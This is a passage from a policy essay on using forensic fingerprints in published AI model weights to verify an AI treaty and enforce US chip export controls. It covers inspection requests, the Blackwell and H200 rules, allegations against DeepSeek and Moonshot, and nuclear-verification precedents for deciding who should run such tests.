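B could ask to inspect the company's declared data centres, but inspectors would probably find only the declared H200s there, which would embarrass B and leave open whether A had cheated. The company's offices are a better target, because B knows where they are, and the people who ran the training work there. Wasil and colleagues include developers among the targets for inspection, using interviews, document audits and code reviews. The records may still be on servers elsewhere, so the treaty should require developers to produce a named model's records wherever they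 are stored.

A could also name the training site in its reply. If A said that the company had rented its chips from a data centre in country C, B could ask C to confirm this. If A did not name a site, B would have to wait for a satellite image or a whistleblower to suggest one.

If B knows where the chips are, it should use its right to skip the request for clarification and ask for an inspection at once. In the timetable above, 27 days pass between the clarification request and the inspection. A thousand B300s fit in about 125 servers, which a few lorries could take away in a day. B loses little by asking for clarification first if it doesn't know where the chips are.

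A might also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or make refusal itself a violation. The second option suits model evidence well, because B could show that A had failed to produce the required records without needing a site address.

### Objections

*False alarms.* If an inspectorate tests 200 models a year from honest developers and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it will send two mistaken requests for clarification. At 12 percent, the highest rate compatible with DePue's 24 correct results, it would send 24, more than the 20 inspections a year that Scher and colleagues allow in any one country. A mistaken request is tolerable if the company can answer it in a few days. But a small developer may not have kept a starting checkpoint or its job logs, and it would then look guilty when it had only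 been careless. The treaty would need to specify in advance which records developers must keep.

A government could harass a rival company with requests, to delay its product or learn about its operations. The annual limit on requests would help, as would making governments pay for abusive ones. A council could also identify a baseless request more easily than usual, because its members could repeat the forensic test before voting. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that governments are more likely to request inspections too rarely than too often.

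These safeguards work less well when the match is real but lawful. If a company rents Blackwells abroad for all its models, every model will match. Once inspectors had confirmed the rental, the treaty could bar further requests about the same chip type unless the accuser had new evidence. But a company could then use a small lawful rental as cover for smuggled chips of the same type.

The records that would clear a developer most quickly reveal very little about its trade secrets. A starting checkpoint contains random numbers, and an open-weight model's design is already public. Later checkpoints and training data are sensitive, so the experts should test them on a machine that both sides trust and report only whether the results match.

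A physical visit is harder to arrange. In a chemical plant, the inspected state may cover equipment and log off computers, and inspectors can still take samples, but logging off the computers in a data centre would hide the evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring equipment. That would protect secrets, but it would suit routine inspections better than the search for one undeclared cluster.

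The most serious objection to letting forensic findings trigger inspections is that developers would have one more reason to keep their weights private or clean them before release. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means, and negotiators could extend this ban to cleaning weights. The extension would be hard to enforce, since a developer can have innocent reasons to reset unused rows.

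A better answer is to require every developer, open or closed, to deposit a hash of its starting values with the treaty body before any large training run. This is one small part of the scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. An honest open developer could then answer an accusation within hours. Inspectors would still need access to a closed model's weights to check that the deposited hash belonged to it, so closed developers would remain harder to check, and there would still be some incentive to stop publishing.

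## What part can model analysis play in chip export-control cases?

American export law already reaches the companies that sell and host AI chips, although no treaty gives inspectors a right to enter an AI developer's offices. Investigators can demand Nvidia's sales records, visit a data centre with the host government's help and bring criminal charges. A fingerprint in a published model can help them decide whose records to demand. It proves little by itself, because export law mostly punishes moving chips, and a model's weights show only what somebody did with the chips afterwards.

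### The rules on chips and buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, a GB200 about 40,000 and a GB300 about 60,000. Exporting any of them to China requires a licence, but an exporter's chances of getting one differ greatly by chip.

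The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets officials judge applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Faster chips, including every Blackwell in DePue's study, still face a presumption of denial. An exporter who wants the gentler review must accept several conditions:

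- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

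The US government also takes 25 percent of the sales, Mahadik reports.

The gentler review applies only to buyers located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, officials start from a presumption of denial, so getting a licence is harder than it would be for the same chips in China. Some exporters had wondered whether sales to such subsidiaries needed a licence at all, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the requirement in January 2025 and the Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates, and have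 needed one since November 2023. Legitimate data centres may keep using the chips they already have until further notice.

Renting access to chips was still possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force three days later, requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies with Chinese parents. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has an American parent and the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among these destinations, with an exception for approved companies.

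According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a group of linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's conversion of this threshold to about 750 H100s or H200s. The same calculation gives about 300 GB200s or 200 GB300s.

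### The parts of a violation

An investigator must establish several facts to prove an illegal chip export, and a fingerprint is relevant to only some of them.

| Element | What the investigator needs to show | What a fingerprint adds |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | The chip is of a type that needs a licence | Good evidence for a Blackwell, little for a Hopper |
| Transfer | Somebody exported, re-exported or handed over the chip | Nothing about who did it or how |
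| Destination or end user | The chip went to China or to a company with a Chinese parent | A link to the developer of the model, but no place and no owner |
| No licence | Commerce did not approve the transfer | Nothing, though Commerce can check its own files |
| Knowledge | The seller knew, or had good reason to know, where the chip was going | Nothing |

A company that ships Blackwells to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires wilful conduct. The remote-access rule makes knowledge part of the licence requirement, so a supplier needs a licence only if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the data centre will provide computing above the limit to companies with Chinese parents.

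Under the export regulations, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, which would include a shell company that rents chips for a Chinese laboratory.

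A fingerprint can't show what a seller knew in 2025. But once a study has publicly linked a company to Blackwell chips, a reseller who gets an order from one of that company's regular middlemen has a reason to ask more questions, and prosecutors could later cite the study if the reseller asked none. This use is modest, but it doesn't require evidence strong enough to convict the developer.

### Why a Hopper pattern proves so little

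The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same layout, but the law has treated each differently. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China freely until the US tightened its rules in October 2023. The H100 has needed a licence since 2022. The H200 also needs one, but since January 2026 a sale to a Chinese buyer has had a realistic chance of approval.

If an examiner finds a Hopper pattern in a Chinese model released in 2025, the developer might have started training it on H800s bought lawfully in 2023, on smuggled H100s or on rented Hopper chips. The pattern can't distinguish between these cases. For a model trained in late 2026, licensed H200s are another possible explanation.

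Licence files could help a little in narrowing down where a company's chips came from. A licence names the buyer and the quantity, so Commerce can use it as a declaration of how many H200s the company was allowed to receive. If the company's model needed far more Hopper chips than that, the rest came from somewhere else. But Commerce would also have to know how many old H800s the company still owned, and it has no complete record of who resold them.

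Blackwells are easier because no Chinese buyer has had an ordinary licensing route for them, which leaves rental as the main lawful explanation.

### Was renting legal?

For years, lawyers generally thought that a Chinese company could legally rent time on chips it was not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would have been unnecessary if BIS could already control rentals.

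The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips while China's legal imports fell. Many of their new data centres served Chinese customers.

BIS now says that this business has been illegal since 2023. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now reads those words as covering chips that someone else owns but uses to serve a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". A data-centre owner would have a strong defence, since it could say that older BIS advice allowed what it did.

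All six Blackwell models came out before the new rule took effect. If their developers rented the chips, the forensic evidence would be the same whether BIS or the data-centre owners are right about the law. Better tests on the weights can't resolve that dispute, so a court may have to.

The rule will make a Blackwell fingerprint more incriminating in future models. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If a Chinese developer starts a large training run after that date and publishes a model with a Blackwell fingerprint, most of the lawful explanations will no longer apply. The data centre might still have a licence, which Commerce could look up. The developer might also have reused older weights or rented chips in the United States, since the rule concerns overseas data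 centres.

The change will take time to show, because a model's weights do not include its training date. A model released in spring 2027 may have finished pre-training in October 2026.

Compute estimates can also help show whether a training run exceeded the 12 million TPP limit. DePue's best estimates for all five runs are above it, whichever Blackwell product the developers used. The 2,000 to 3,000 chips he estimates for Kimi K3 would total about seven to ten times the limit if they were GB200s, and more if they were GB300s. His lowest estimates for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are 200 and 250 chips, so an accused data centre could argue that those two runs used the slower B200 and stayed below the limit.

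### The allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

The public case against the two companies comes from four sources, which cover different elements of a violation.

| Date | Allegation | Elements it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Information: smugglers bought Blackwells for data centres abroad, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek | Item, transfer, destination |
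| February 2026 | A senior US official, to Reuters: DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells, believed to be in Inner Mongolia | Item, destination |
| July 2026 | Michael Kratsios, White House: Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand | Item, end user |
| November 2026 | DePue: six models from four companies fit Blackwell layouts | Item |

The Information's account has the most detail about how the chips moved. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers installed the chips in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited until companies that develop server equipment had inspected the installations, and then took them apart. If this is right, the original sale may have been lawful and the offence was the later shipment to China. However, the sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a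 document showing such a shipment.

The American official who spoke to Reuters would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to The Decoder. A prosecutor would most need evidence of that transfer. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department answered Reuters.

Kratsios made two allegations that the law treats separately. Selling GB300 servers to a company headquartered in China without a licence is illegal, wherever the servers are located. If Moonshot only rented servers in Thailand, whether it broke the law depends on the dispute about past rentals. DePue's result for Kimi K3 is consistent with both allegations.

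DePue's study makes one part of these allegations much harder to deny. Before November, DeepSeek could have said that it trained V4 entirely on H800s, and outsiders could have cited only unnamed sources to dispute it. To say so now, DeepSeek would have to explain why a B300 reproduces 445 rows bit for bit.

The remote-access rule came out four days after the study. It is a general measure, not a penalty against either company. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) links it to a different affair, the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job. He had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence.

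### Cases built on sales records and paperwork

The Megaspeed investigation shows how Commerce builds a case without analysing any AI model. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised by the government technology news site MeriTalk, Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring picked up signs that chips were being diverted. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

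Records like these cover the elements of a case that model weights can't. They show who bought the chips, when and for which address, and a site visit shows whether the chips are still there. They often don't show who used the computing power, though, and analysing a model might help with that. If a data centre's logs listed a Chinese laboratory as a customer, and that laboratory's next model was consistent with training on the same line of chips, the two findings would support each other.

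The case also moved slowly even though the evidence was good. In November 2026, more than a year after the visit, the departments still spoke of criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated national security warnings. If she is right, the delay came from the government's reluctance to act, and a forensic report on a model would not have changed that.

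Cantwell also cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. DePue's results provide a partial check on the reports about Alibaba. The company's newest models with available weights are still consistent with training on Nvidia's Hopper chips. This doesn't contradict the reports, because Hoppers are also advanced chips and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

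Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, targeted a network smuggling chips out of the United States itself. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the network moved at least $160 million worth of H100s, H200s and related items. Front companies bought the chips, and workers in American warehouses relabelled them with a made-up brand name. The export papers described them as generic computer parts. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have charged two other businessmen and allege that one of them helped stage sham inspections.

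A false label doesn't change the number of processors on a chip, so a model trained on these GPUs would still have carried a Hopper pattern. That pattern would have been useless as evidence, because lawful H800s leave the same one. Prosecutors did not need to know which models the chips trained, or whether they trained any. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. That would not excuse the earlier smuggling, but it made similar Hopper patterns even harder to interpret.

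### Two earlier forensic precedents

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip. It found a die made by TSMC, which US rules bar from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC reported the matter to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

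Commerce responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two rules on the same day, one that tightened the controls on advanced chips and another that added more Chinese and Singaporean organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

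The teardown worked so well because a die can be traced to a customer. TSMC makes each design for the company that ordered it, so one physical sample pointed to one set of orders. A Blackwell layout can be traced only to a product that Nvidia has sold to many buyers. Each chip has a serial number that could identify the sale, but the serial number doesn't affect the model's starting values.

Tencent's 2024 paper on its open-weight model Hunyuan-Large provides a precedent for the compute estimate. The paper reports 52 billion active parameters and about 7 trillion training tokens, which imply about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the standard formula. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had trained a large model on Nvidia's H20 chips in a facility that very likely broke a US rule on supercomputers. The argument relied on the facility's size, since Nvidia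 could sell the H20 to China without a licence at the time and identifying the chip would not have revealed a violation.

At 35 percent utilization, a three-month run of that size would need about 5,400 H20s. But the supercomputer rule limits how much computing power a buyer may put into a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to know how closely Tencent packed its machines, and could not normally learn that from a paper or a model. The Tencent analysis apparently led to no penalty as visible as those that followed the teardown.

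### Where a finding would be useful

Investigators can use a fingerprint to choose which kind of sale to look for. Nvidia sells most GB200s and GB300s in racks of 72, so DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 implies about 28 to 42 racks. Few buyers in Southeast Asia can have received that many before the summer of 2026, and investigators could begin with those who did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 fit the B200 or B300, which usually come eight to a server, so investigators would need to search a different and probably longer list of customers for those models.

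Model analysis can help justify subpoenas. Commerce can demand records from American companies without first proving a violation, as long as the records are relevant to a lawful inquiry. A replicated finding that a model's fingerprint matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips would easily meet that test. Nvidia and the American server makers and cloud companies would have to answer. DeepSeek could ignore such a demand, and a data centre in Malaysia might answer only if its own government insisted. Commerce now has more leverage over such governments, because the November rule includes a warning that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules. But a fingerprint doesn't reveal which country is involved, so officials can't use it to work out which government to press.

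Model analysis could support Entity List decisions. A listing needs only reasonable cause, and officials could combine a fingerprint with the intelligence they already claim to have. A listing might have less effect than it sounds, though. DeepSeek already can't lawfully buy Blackwells, so a listing would mainly end its access to other American technology and any chance of getting licensed H200s. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, and the company still publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. A listing also would not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the rule that would include them until 10 January 2027.

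Commerce could also list the data centre. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement under which a foreign company risks listing if it trains a model for a Chinese company and the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Officials would have to find the data centre by means other than model analysis.

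Model analysis is most practical for testing what companies claim when they seek H200 licences. An exporter must describe the buyer's security measures and remote users, and false statements to Commerce are violations in themselves. Before approving a sale, officials could search the buyer's published models for a Blackwell pattern and ask for an explanation of any match. They would not have to prove smuggling, because under a case-by-case policy they can refuse an applicant whose answer doesn't convince them. A buyer that had rented Blackwell chips lawfully could show its invoices. The check would not work on a buyer that had never published a model.

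## Who should do the analysis: national intelligence agencies or an international body?

A US official who finds a Blackwell pattern in a licence applicant's model can refuse the licence without persuading anyone else. But a government that accuses another under a treaty has to persuade the other members, and some will have reasons to dismiss the accusation. They will want to know who did the analysis and whether they can repeat it.

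Anyone can test a published model, so an intelligence agency, a treaty secretariat and an independent researcher with a rented chip could all find the same fingerprint. They differ in what other information they have and in who trusts their findings.

### What intelligence agencies can add

An intelligence agency can look for facts that a model's weights don't contain. Intercepted messages between a developer and its data centre might reveal where the chips are and when a run took place. Export filings name buyers, whereas outsiders usually see only totals. For example, UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, but that figure doesn't show who used them. Captured files could be the most useful, because a training log would show the token count and the failed runs.

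Intelligence agencies sometimes share what they collect with international bodies. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel gave copies to the IAEA. The IAEA compared the documents with its own information, asked Iran for access to related sites and found uranium particles there.

More often, governments ask others to trust them. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House cited US intelligence when it accused Moonshot in July and threatened sanctions. Governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's had no way to check the claim about the chips. They could see only that the United States was defending an American company and a lead in AI.

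Other states can distrust even an honest agency, because it chooses which findings to release. If an agency tests 200 models and announces one match, outsiders need to know about the other 199 tests to judge how surprising the match is.

### How the test-ban treaty divides the work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty separates collecting evidence from reaching a verdict. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a network of stations that monitor for explosions and radioactive gas. Host countries own the stations, but the data go to an International Data Centre. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the centre must give every member equal access to all its data, raw and processed, and share its analytical techniques with any member that asks. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

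Member states make the final judgement on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, as Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, so the centre does not decide whether somebody broke the treaty. Members may also use their own intelligence if they gather it lawfully.

The United States has its own intelligence entity that looks for nuclear explosions, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. A national service can be faster than an international one. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the US government announced within a week that its air samples contained radioactive debris. A CTBTO station in Canada detected xenon gas from the test about a week after that announcement.

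In February 2026 the two systems disagreed in public. The State Department accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, in a large underground cavity that muffled the explosion. The CTBTO (2026) answered the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February a US official, Christopher Yeaw, described a signal recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed in a second statement that there had been two very small events, 12 seconds apart.

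Many analysts could examine the same signals, so they could argue about them in detail. NORSAR is a Norwegian seismological institute, and *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) is from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute.

| Who | Reading of the signals from 22 June 2020 |
|---|---|
| US State Department | A nuclear explosion, equivalent to about 10 tonnes of TNT if the cavity had not muffled it |
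| CTBTO | Far below the 500 tonnes its network can reliably identify; cause impossible to assess from these data alone |
| NORSAR, as Osugi reports | 3 to 15 tonnes; exact location unknown; possibly small natural earthquakes |
| SWP | Perhaps an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes followed by the collapse of the cavity; evidence inconclusive |

The shared data prevented Washington from settling the matter by assertion, but they were too weak to resolve it. SWP thinks more information from the US would help, but accepts that the US has reasons to protect its sources. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw would not say whether any such information existed. When PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared that month, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. China called the accusation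 a pretext for new American tests.

The secretariat also somewhat damaged its own credibility by mentioning two tiny events of unknown cause only in its second statement. The two statements are compatible, since such events are not the signature of a nuclear test, but Osugi could not see why the secretariat had waited. A body that tests models should report weak matches and failed searches at the outset, or it will seem to have discovered them only under pressure.

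### A data centre for models

An international secretariat for AI could work without monitoring stations by downloading each published frontier model on the day of release, recording its hash, and running a fixed set of tests for seed, chip layout and ancestry. Every member could get the same files from the developer, so the secretariat would mainly contribute a common procedure, a measured error rate and an archive. It would also test every country's models, whereas a national intelligence agency can test only its rivals'. Members without their own laboratories would benefit most.

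Under the test-ban treaty, adding a new monitoring technology requires a formal amendment, which a single member can block. This rule would work badly for AI because forensic examiners will need new tests every few months as developers learn to defeat the old ones. The treaty's operational manuals are easier to change because the secretariat can revise them with the Executive Council's approval. Negotiators of an AI treaty could therefore authorise the analysis of model files in the treaty itself and list the tests in a manual.

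Closed models would be outside the system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together. A developer could bring a closed model to such a site, where examiners would run the agreed tests and take away only the results. The developer would still have to prove that it had brought the right model.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government relied on two pieces of evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the IAEA disputed both.

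The first was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were better suited to artillery rockets. The public heard mostly the CIA's view. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, examined the tubes and the purchase records and questioned the engineers. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

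The other was a bundle of letters about a sale of uranium from Niger. The State Department had held copies since October 2002, but the US gave them to the IAEA only in February. IAEA experts compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found that the letterheads and signatures were wrong. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Thirteen days before the invasion began, ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic.

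The IAEA's staff did not answer to Washington, which made it easier for them to contradict the CIA in public. The agency also had people in Iraq and eventually obtained the letters. American analysts had doubts about both claims, so the national agencies did not lack competence, but other governments could not see the evidence or most of the dissent.

An AI treaty could require an accuser to hand over its evidence before asking for a vote. If a government produced a checkpoint that it said it had captured from a secret run, an independent laboratory could test whether the published model descended from it. A forger could create such a checkpoint by working backwards from the published weights, so the laboratory would also need to check the records of the training between the checkpoint and the published model.

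The IAEA's experience in Iraq is an argument for involving national intelligence agencies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. The inspectors had neither the right nor the information to look elsewhere. In 1992, American satellite photographs helped the agency decide where to look in North Korea.

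### Researchers without a badge

Because DePue published his method, the companies he named can check his results themselves. Neither the White House nor an intelligence agency had offered them a method they could check. But DePue could not find out how the companies got access to the chips, because he has no power to demand invoices or customs records.

A researcher also has no duty to be even-handed. DePue chose which companies to write about, and he used to work for one of their competitors. He doesn't have to respond when a company disputes a result, and he doesn't have to test next year's models. Outside replication would correct errors in the analysis but not a biased choice of targets. Official bodies can be biased too, but a treaty can at least require them to test everyone.

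Independent researchers do best when an official system supplies them with data. NORSAR could challenge the American reading of the 2020 signals because it had the seismic record. Others use commercial satellite images, as Rodgers and Bermudez did to assess the same accusation in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used such images to show new tunnelling and drilling at the site. Outsiders can already analyse published weights, so a treaty would mainly need to let them submit findings.

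### Publishing the method or keeping it

Once DePue published his method, others could confirm it, but developers could also learn to remove the trace it detects. An intelligence agency that had found the method first might have kept it secret and used it to analyze models for years.

In a hypothetical case, one developer in ten is cheating, and a secret test catches 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest developers. Other governments can't examine the test, and they suspect that the accuser would name an innocent rival 30 percent of the time, through error or politics. If the accuser publishes the test, other governments can see that its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but developers may start removing the evidence from their weights, and then the test catches only 20 percent of the cheats.

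| Method | Cheats caught | Accuser's confidence in a match | Other governments' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 80% | 90% | 23% |
| Published, developers careless | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Published, developers clean their weights | 20% | 69% | 69% |

The right choice depends on who has to act. A government can decide whom to investigate or refuse a licence without anyone else's agreement, so it should prefer the secret test for those decisions. The published test is better for a treaty complaint, even though it catches a quarter as many cheats, because other governments would hardly believe a result from the secret one.

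Publishing detection methods helps evaders less in seismology than in model forensics, because a state can muffle an explosion but cannot avoid shaking the ground, while a developer can remove a fingerprint from unused rows in minutes. However, publishing a method does not make it less effective on models that are already public. An agency could therefore use a method secretly for a year or two, then publish it along with everything it had found. If the agency published a hash of the sealed description before the models in question came out, it could also prove that it had not invented the method to fit an accusation.

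Partly disclosing a detection method is worse than publishing it or keeping it secret. In February 2026 an American official predicted that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" of Blackwell chips from its next model. If the government had a working test, the official's remark warned DeepSeek about it without giving anyone else a reason to believe that DeepSeek had used the chips.

A secretariat bound by the test-ban treaty's rules could not keep a method secret, because any member, including the accused state, could ask for it. Methods that depend on secrecy would have to stay with national agencies.

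### What existing bodies could take on

No existing body could act as the secretariat, but four could do parts of its work.

| Body | What its mandate allows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Evaluating American and rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors | Neutrality; any power to compel a foreign company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing of advanced models, mostly with access that developers grant voluntarily | Regulatory powers |
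| International network of AI safety institutes | Joint work on how to test models | China, which was not among its ten founding members; an inspectorate |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Annual reports that summarise existing research, outside the military field | Authority to investigate a company or a state |

CAISI could begin soonest. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it asked CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems, and searching published Chinese models for chip fingerprints would fit that task. The bureau that enforces chip controls is in the same department, so CAISI's findings could reach licensing officers quickly. But because of that connection, Beijing would treat the findings as coming from one side of the dispute.

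The British institute could repeat such tests, and its agreement would add some credibility, though China would point out that Britain is an American ally. The network is better suited to setting up blind trials, because its members already compare testing methods. The UN panel has the broadest membership but can only assess what others have published. It could review whether hardware fingerprinting works in general, and a favourable review would make it harder for an accused state to dismiss the method as an American invention.

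### A mixed arrangement

Wasil and colleagues leave the design of an international AI institution, including its powers and how it makes decisions, to future work. One workable design would combine the three homes as follows:

1. A small secretariat archives every published model above an agreed size, runs only published tests, and sends the code and all results to every member.
2. National agencies and outside researchers may tell the secretariat which model to look at, and may submit new tests. They can keep their sources secret, but a finding doesn't count in a complaint until somebody else has repeated it.
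3. Two outside laboratories, one of them chosen by the accused state, repeat any match.
4. Member states decide what the result means, and whether to vote for an inspection.

The members would also have to agree on how to interpret borderline results, as rivals have done before. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years over whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Both had seismic records but disagreed about how to convert them into yields. In 1988 each side brought its own instruments to a test at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could similarly initialize and train small models on each other's chips, then check whether their examiners got the right answers.

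Governments with strong intelligence services may think that such a secretariat would teach their rivals how to evade detection. The design tries to address this by letting agencies keep their best methods to themselves, but then the secretariat would have only the tests that careful cheaters already know how to defeat. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 partly because of doubts that anyone could verify it in Russia and China.

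China could object that the archive would consist largely of Chinese models. The only remedy is for American companies to bring their weights to the neutral data centre, but OpenAI or Anthropic would be reluctant to do so if Chinese officials helped to guard the building. Unless American companies agreed, China would have little reason to accept the rest of the arrangement.

Money is a smaller problem. SWP reports that the United States had not paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO by August, and any large contributor could put financial pressure on an AI secretariat in the same way. But renting chips and storing model files costs far less than running more than 300 monitoring stations, so other members could probably make up the shortfall.

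The delay is harder to defend. Two repeat tests and a round of questions might take several weeks, and a government that believes a rival is close to a dangerous capability may not wait. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though it already had the IAEA's findings on the tubes and the Niger letters.
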